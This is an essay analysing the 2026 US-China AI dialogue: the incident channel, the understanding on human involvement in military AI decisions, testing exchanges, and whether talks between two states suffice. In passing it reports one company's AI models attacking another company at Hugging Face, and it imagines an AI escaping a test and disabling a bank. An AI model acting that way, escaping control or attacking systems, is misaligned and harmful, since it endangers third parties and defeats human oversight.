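The new AI talks began as part of a trade negotiation. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026) quotes China's commerce ministry as saying that the first AI dialogue took place during the eighth round of trade consultations, shortly before Xi's state visit to Washington in September. The AI talks are easy to arrange because the officials are already meeting about trade, but a quarrel over tariffs could interrupt them.

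Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives China's official list of results from the state visit. The seventh item sets up a channel for AI incidents and an "AI Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November. The two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible".

The American version is a White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). The White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue". Stan (2026) reports in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the White House promised the next exchange "by November". Trump uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, so the talks are not confined to superintelligence in the usual sense. The White House says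 both leaders agreed to adopt the term, but China's list refers only to AI. The difference hardly matters for a dialogue, but a treaty restricting superintelligence would need a definition that both governments accepted.

Neither government has explained what the incident channel is for. Berkowitz (2026) writes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is unclear which incidents would justify using it and what each side would tell the other. According to Stan, the United States had proposed before the summit that alerts cover incidents that amount to national security threats. That standard might exclude events like the July break-in at Hugging Face, in which one American company's models attacked another American company.

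Reporting is also likely to be awkward, because a government that describes what its AI did reveals the AI's capabilities. It may prefer to keep quiet if it thinks nobody will trace the incident. The 1972 agreement between the American and Soviet navies on incidents at sea was more specific. It set out how ships should manoeuvre near each other and which signals they should use, so each navy could tell when the other had broken the rules.

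### Human control of military decisions

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, during a summit of Pacific economies in Shenzhen. The next day the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that they had agreed humans should be involved in any military decisions made with AI. Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) also quotes him giving a narrower version, that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

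The narrower promise would let an officer order an attack and leave drones to choose the targets, while the broader one would require a person to take part in each choice. Even then, "involved" could mean anything from studying the evidence to pressing a button. Neither side has explained how the understanding will work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

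The Chinese account is even vaguer. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi said the two countries should coordinate against AI safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". It presents this as Xi's own view and does not mention an agreement on military decisions. Bessent may have described a real understanding that Beijing chose not to publicise, or he may have presented a general remark as a commitment.

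In Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed a narrower principle, that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Shenzhen understanding would go further if it covers conventional weapons, but it would be very hard to verify. Inspectors could count the chips in a data centre, but a targeting system may need only a few chips, and an army could change its software to remove the need for human approval.

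The understanding is also limited to how armed forces use AI. It doesn't cover how companies develop it, so both countries could comply fully and still race to superintelligence.

### The exchange due in November

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the Shenzhen meeting would advance the new dialogue. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command.

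It is unclear whether officials then held a separate session. Xinhua's report on Shenzhen doesn't mention one, and neither government is known to have published shared testing methods. The two presidents did discuss AI in November, so both governments could reasonably count that conversation as the promised exchange. In that case, the exchange's only reported result is the military understanding.

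| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Regular talks | "Super Intelligence Dialogue", next exchange by November | "AI Dialogue", next exchange in November |
| Incidents | A bilateral channel | A bilateral channel |
| Testing before release | Bessent expected an exchange of best practices | Absent from the list of results |
| Military decisions | Trump and Xi agreed that humans should be involved | Xi called for AI to remain under human control |

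### What neither government has promised

The two governments have not agreed on a training threshold, inspections or a limit on chips. Either could start a training run ten times larger than any before it without telling the other. They have not set penalties for failing to report an incident, and the September announcements do not include other states in the dialogue or the channel.

The commitments could still be useful if the two countries later agreed to a pause. If American officials misread satellite images of a Chinese data centre and raised a false alarm, they could ask about it through an existing channel before Washington decided to restart its own programme. Shared testing methods would help with an arrangement like Plan A, which needs both governments to measure capability the same way. However, neither the channel nor the testing would reveal a secret project, because the government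 running the project would not mention it.

### Different positions and continuing disputes

Trump wants to talk about AI without accepting new limits on it. In September he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports his warning in Shenzhen that regulation could hamper innovation. His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, welcomed the dialogue but wrote that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", in a post that Stan quotes.

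China speaks more warmly about cooperation. It called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). Its foreign minister, Wang Yi, said the two leaders had agreed to make good use of the talks and prevent the misuse of AI, according to The New Indian Express' *Xi-Trump summit advances strategic stability in China-US ties* (2026). China did not offer to slow its AI development in either statement. A country that is behind can also easily support the principle of human control, since it can keep building stronger systems while maintaining that people control them.

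The talks have continued alongside serious disputes. Before the May summit, Kratsios accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal American frontier AI, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026). The American security agencies published their accusations about distillation on 8 September, 15 days before Xi's state visit began. Xi still came, which suggests that both governments can keep such disputes separate from the talks when they want to.

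The United States also still restricts chip sales to China. Bessent told CNBC that Nvidia's H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy under licence, and that Chinese companies had ordered few because they were trying to build their own supply. He thought those companies were probably many years behind. He also played down differences between the Treasury and the Commerce Department over the restrictions, so American policy may not be entirely settled.

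Bessent considers American laboratories' lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. An administration that believes this will find it hard to accept a pause that lets China catch up, but it can accept an incident channel because that would not reduce the American lead.

Sanctions could also cause trouble. When the United States sanctioned Chinese refineries for buying Iranian oil, Beijing ordered companies not to comply, Axios reports. Most plans for a halt rely on sanctions against states that stay out, so China would have to help enforce the kind of measures it now tells its companies to ignore.

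### Pressure from the companies' own staff

"Pacing the Frontier", signed by 1,224 AI company employees, called on the US government to support an international effort to build the means of slowing AI development. The September commitments do not provide those means, which would have to include a way for each country to check that the others had slowed down. Neither an incident channel nor an exchange of testing methods makes such checks possible.

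The signatories did not ask for a slowdown now, so a government could do everything they requested and never use the tools. That probably helped the statement attract people who disagree about whether a slowdown is needed. People who oppose any slowdown may still object, since the tools would make one easier to impose.

For people who want an early halt, the weakness of the request is the time it would take. The AI Futures Project estimates that developing the monitoring devices for Plan A would take up to two years. In two years, at the current rate, the largest training run could grow between 16-fold and 25-fold, from about 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP to roughly 2 × 10²⁸. This is a reason to start developing the devices early, whether or not one favours a slowdown. If the US government waits until it is convinced that it needs to slow down, it will need another year or two before it can check whether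 China has slowed down too.

### Whether two states are the right place to start

The case for talks between two states is that they are quick and include the countries with the most capable AI. The United States and China agreed in May to talk and held a first session in September. A negotiation among dozens of governments might have spent those months settling procedure.

Former American officials quoted by Chow add that the talks give Washington valuable insight into China's advances and the risks it faces. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the September summit produced no major breakthroughs, but that analysts valued its new working groups because these could keep disputes from escalating.

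Supporters can also point to the hotline that Washington and Moscow agreed to in June 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. Less than two months later, the two governments and Britain signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests. This shows that a modest agreement between rivals need not delay a larger one, though the hotline probably didn't cause the treaty, which the three governments had been negotiating for years.

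Critics of a two-state approach worry about the countries left out, since a model can do damage far from where it was trained. If a Chinese company's AI escaped from a test and disabled a bank in Singapore, Beijing could use the new channel to tell Washington, but the September agreement does not commit it to telling Singapore.

Many states can also reach an agreement quickly. When a reactor at Chernobyl exploded in April 1986, the Soviet government made no public announcement for two days, until after Swedish technicians had detected the fallout. Five months later, governments adopted a convention that requires states to notify any country that an accident's radiation might affect, and it came into force within weeks. It helped that the International Atomic Energy Agency already existed, and radiation is easier to detect than a misbehaving AI system. Still, governments agreed on a notification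 rule open to every state in about the time Washington and Beijing took to agree on a bilateral channel.

The two governments' record of keeping agreements and staying in contact is another concern. In 2015 Barack Obama and Xi promised that neither government would hack companies to steal trade secrets, and American officials later accused China of breaking that promise. In February 2023 China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after US forces shot down a Chinese balloon. In July 2024 Beijing suspended arms-control talks over American weapons sales to Taiwan. The United States withdrew in 2018 from a nuclear agreement with Iran that China had also joined, although inspectors had found that Iran was complying.

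This history is a strong reason not to base a pause on promises alone, but a weaker reason to oppose the channel, which requires little and would leave neither country worse off if one failed to answer.

Leaders outside the two countries had objected to this kind of arrangement before the dialogue existed. UN secretary-general António Guterres told an AI summit in Delhi in February 2026 that a handful of countries cannot decide the future of AI. In January, Canadian prime minister Mark Carney had called for democracies to cooperate on AI so they would not have to choose between "hegemons" and "hyperscalers".

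The UN has tried to give other countries a say through a scientific panel of 40 experts and a forum on AI governance open to all UN members. The General Assembly appointed the panel in February by 117 votes to two, with the United States voting against. China can hold two-way talks with Washington and still offer smaller states a place in its AI cooperation organisation, while Washington offers them Pax Silica.

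Trump and Xi will probably meet for a fourth time this year at the G20 summit in Miami in December, alongside several of the governments that a wider agreement would need. But according to Stan, the United States has asked the G20 not to govern AI.
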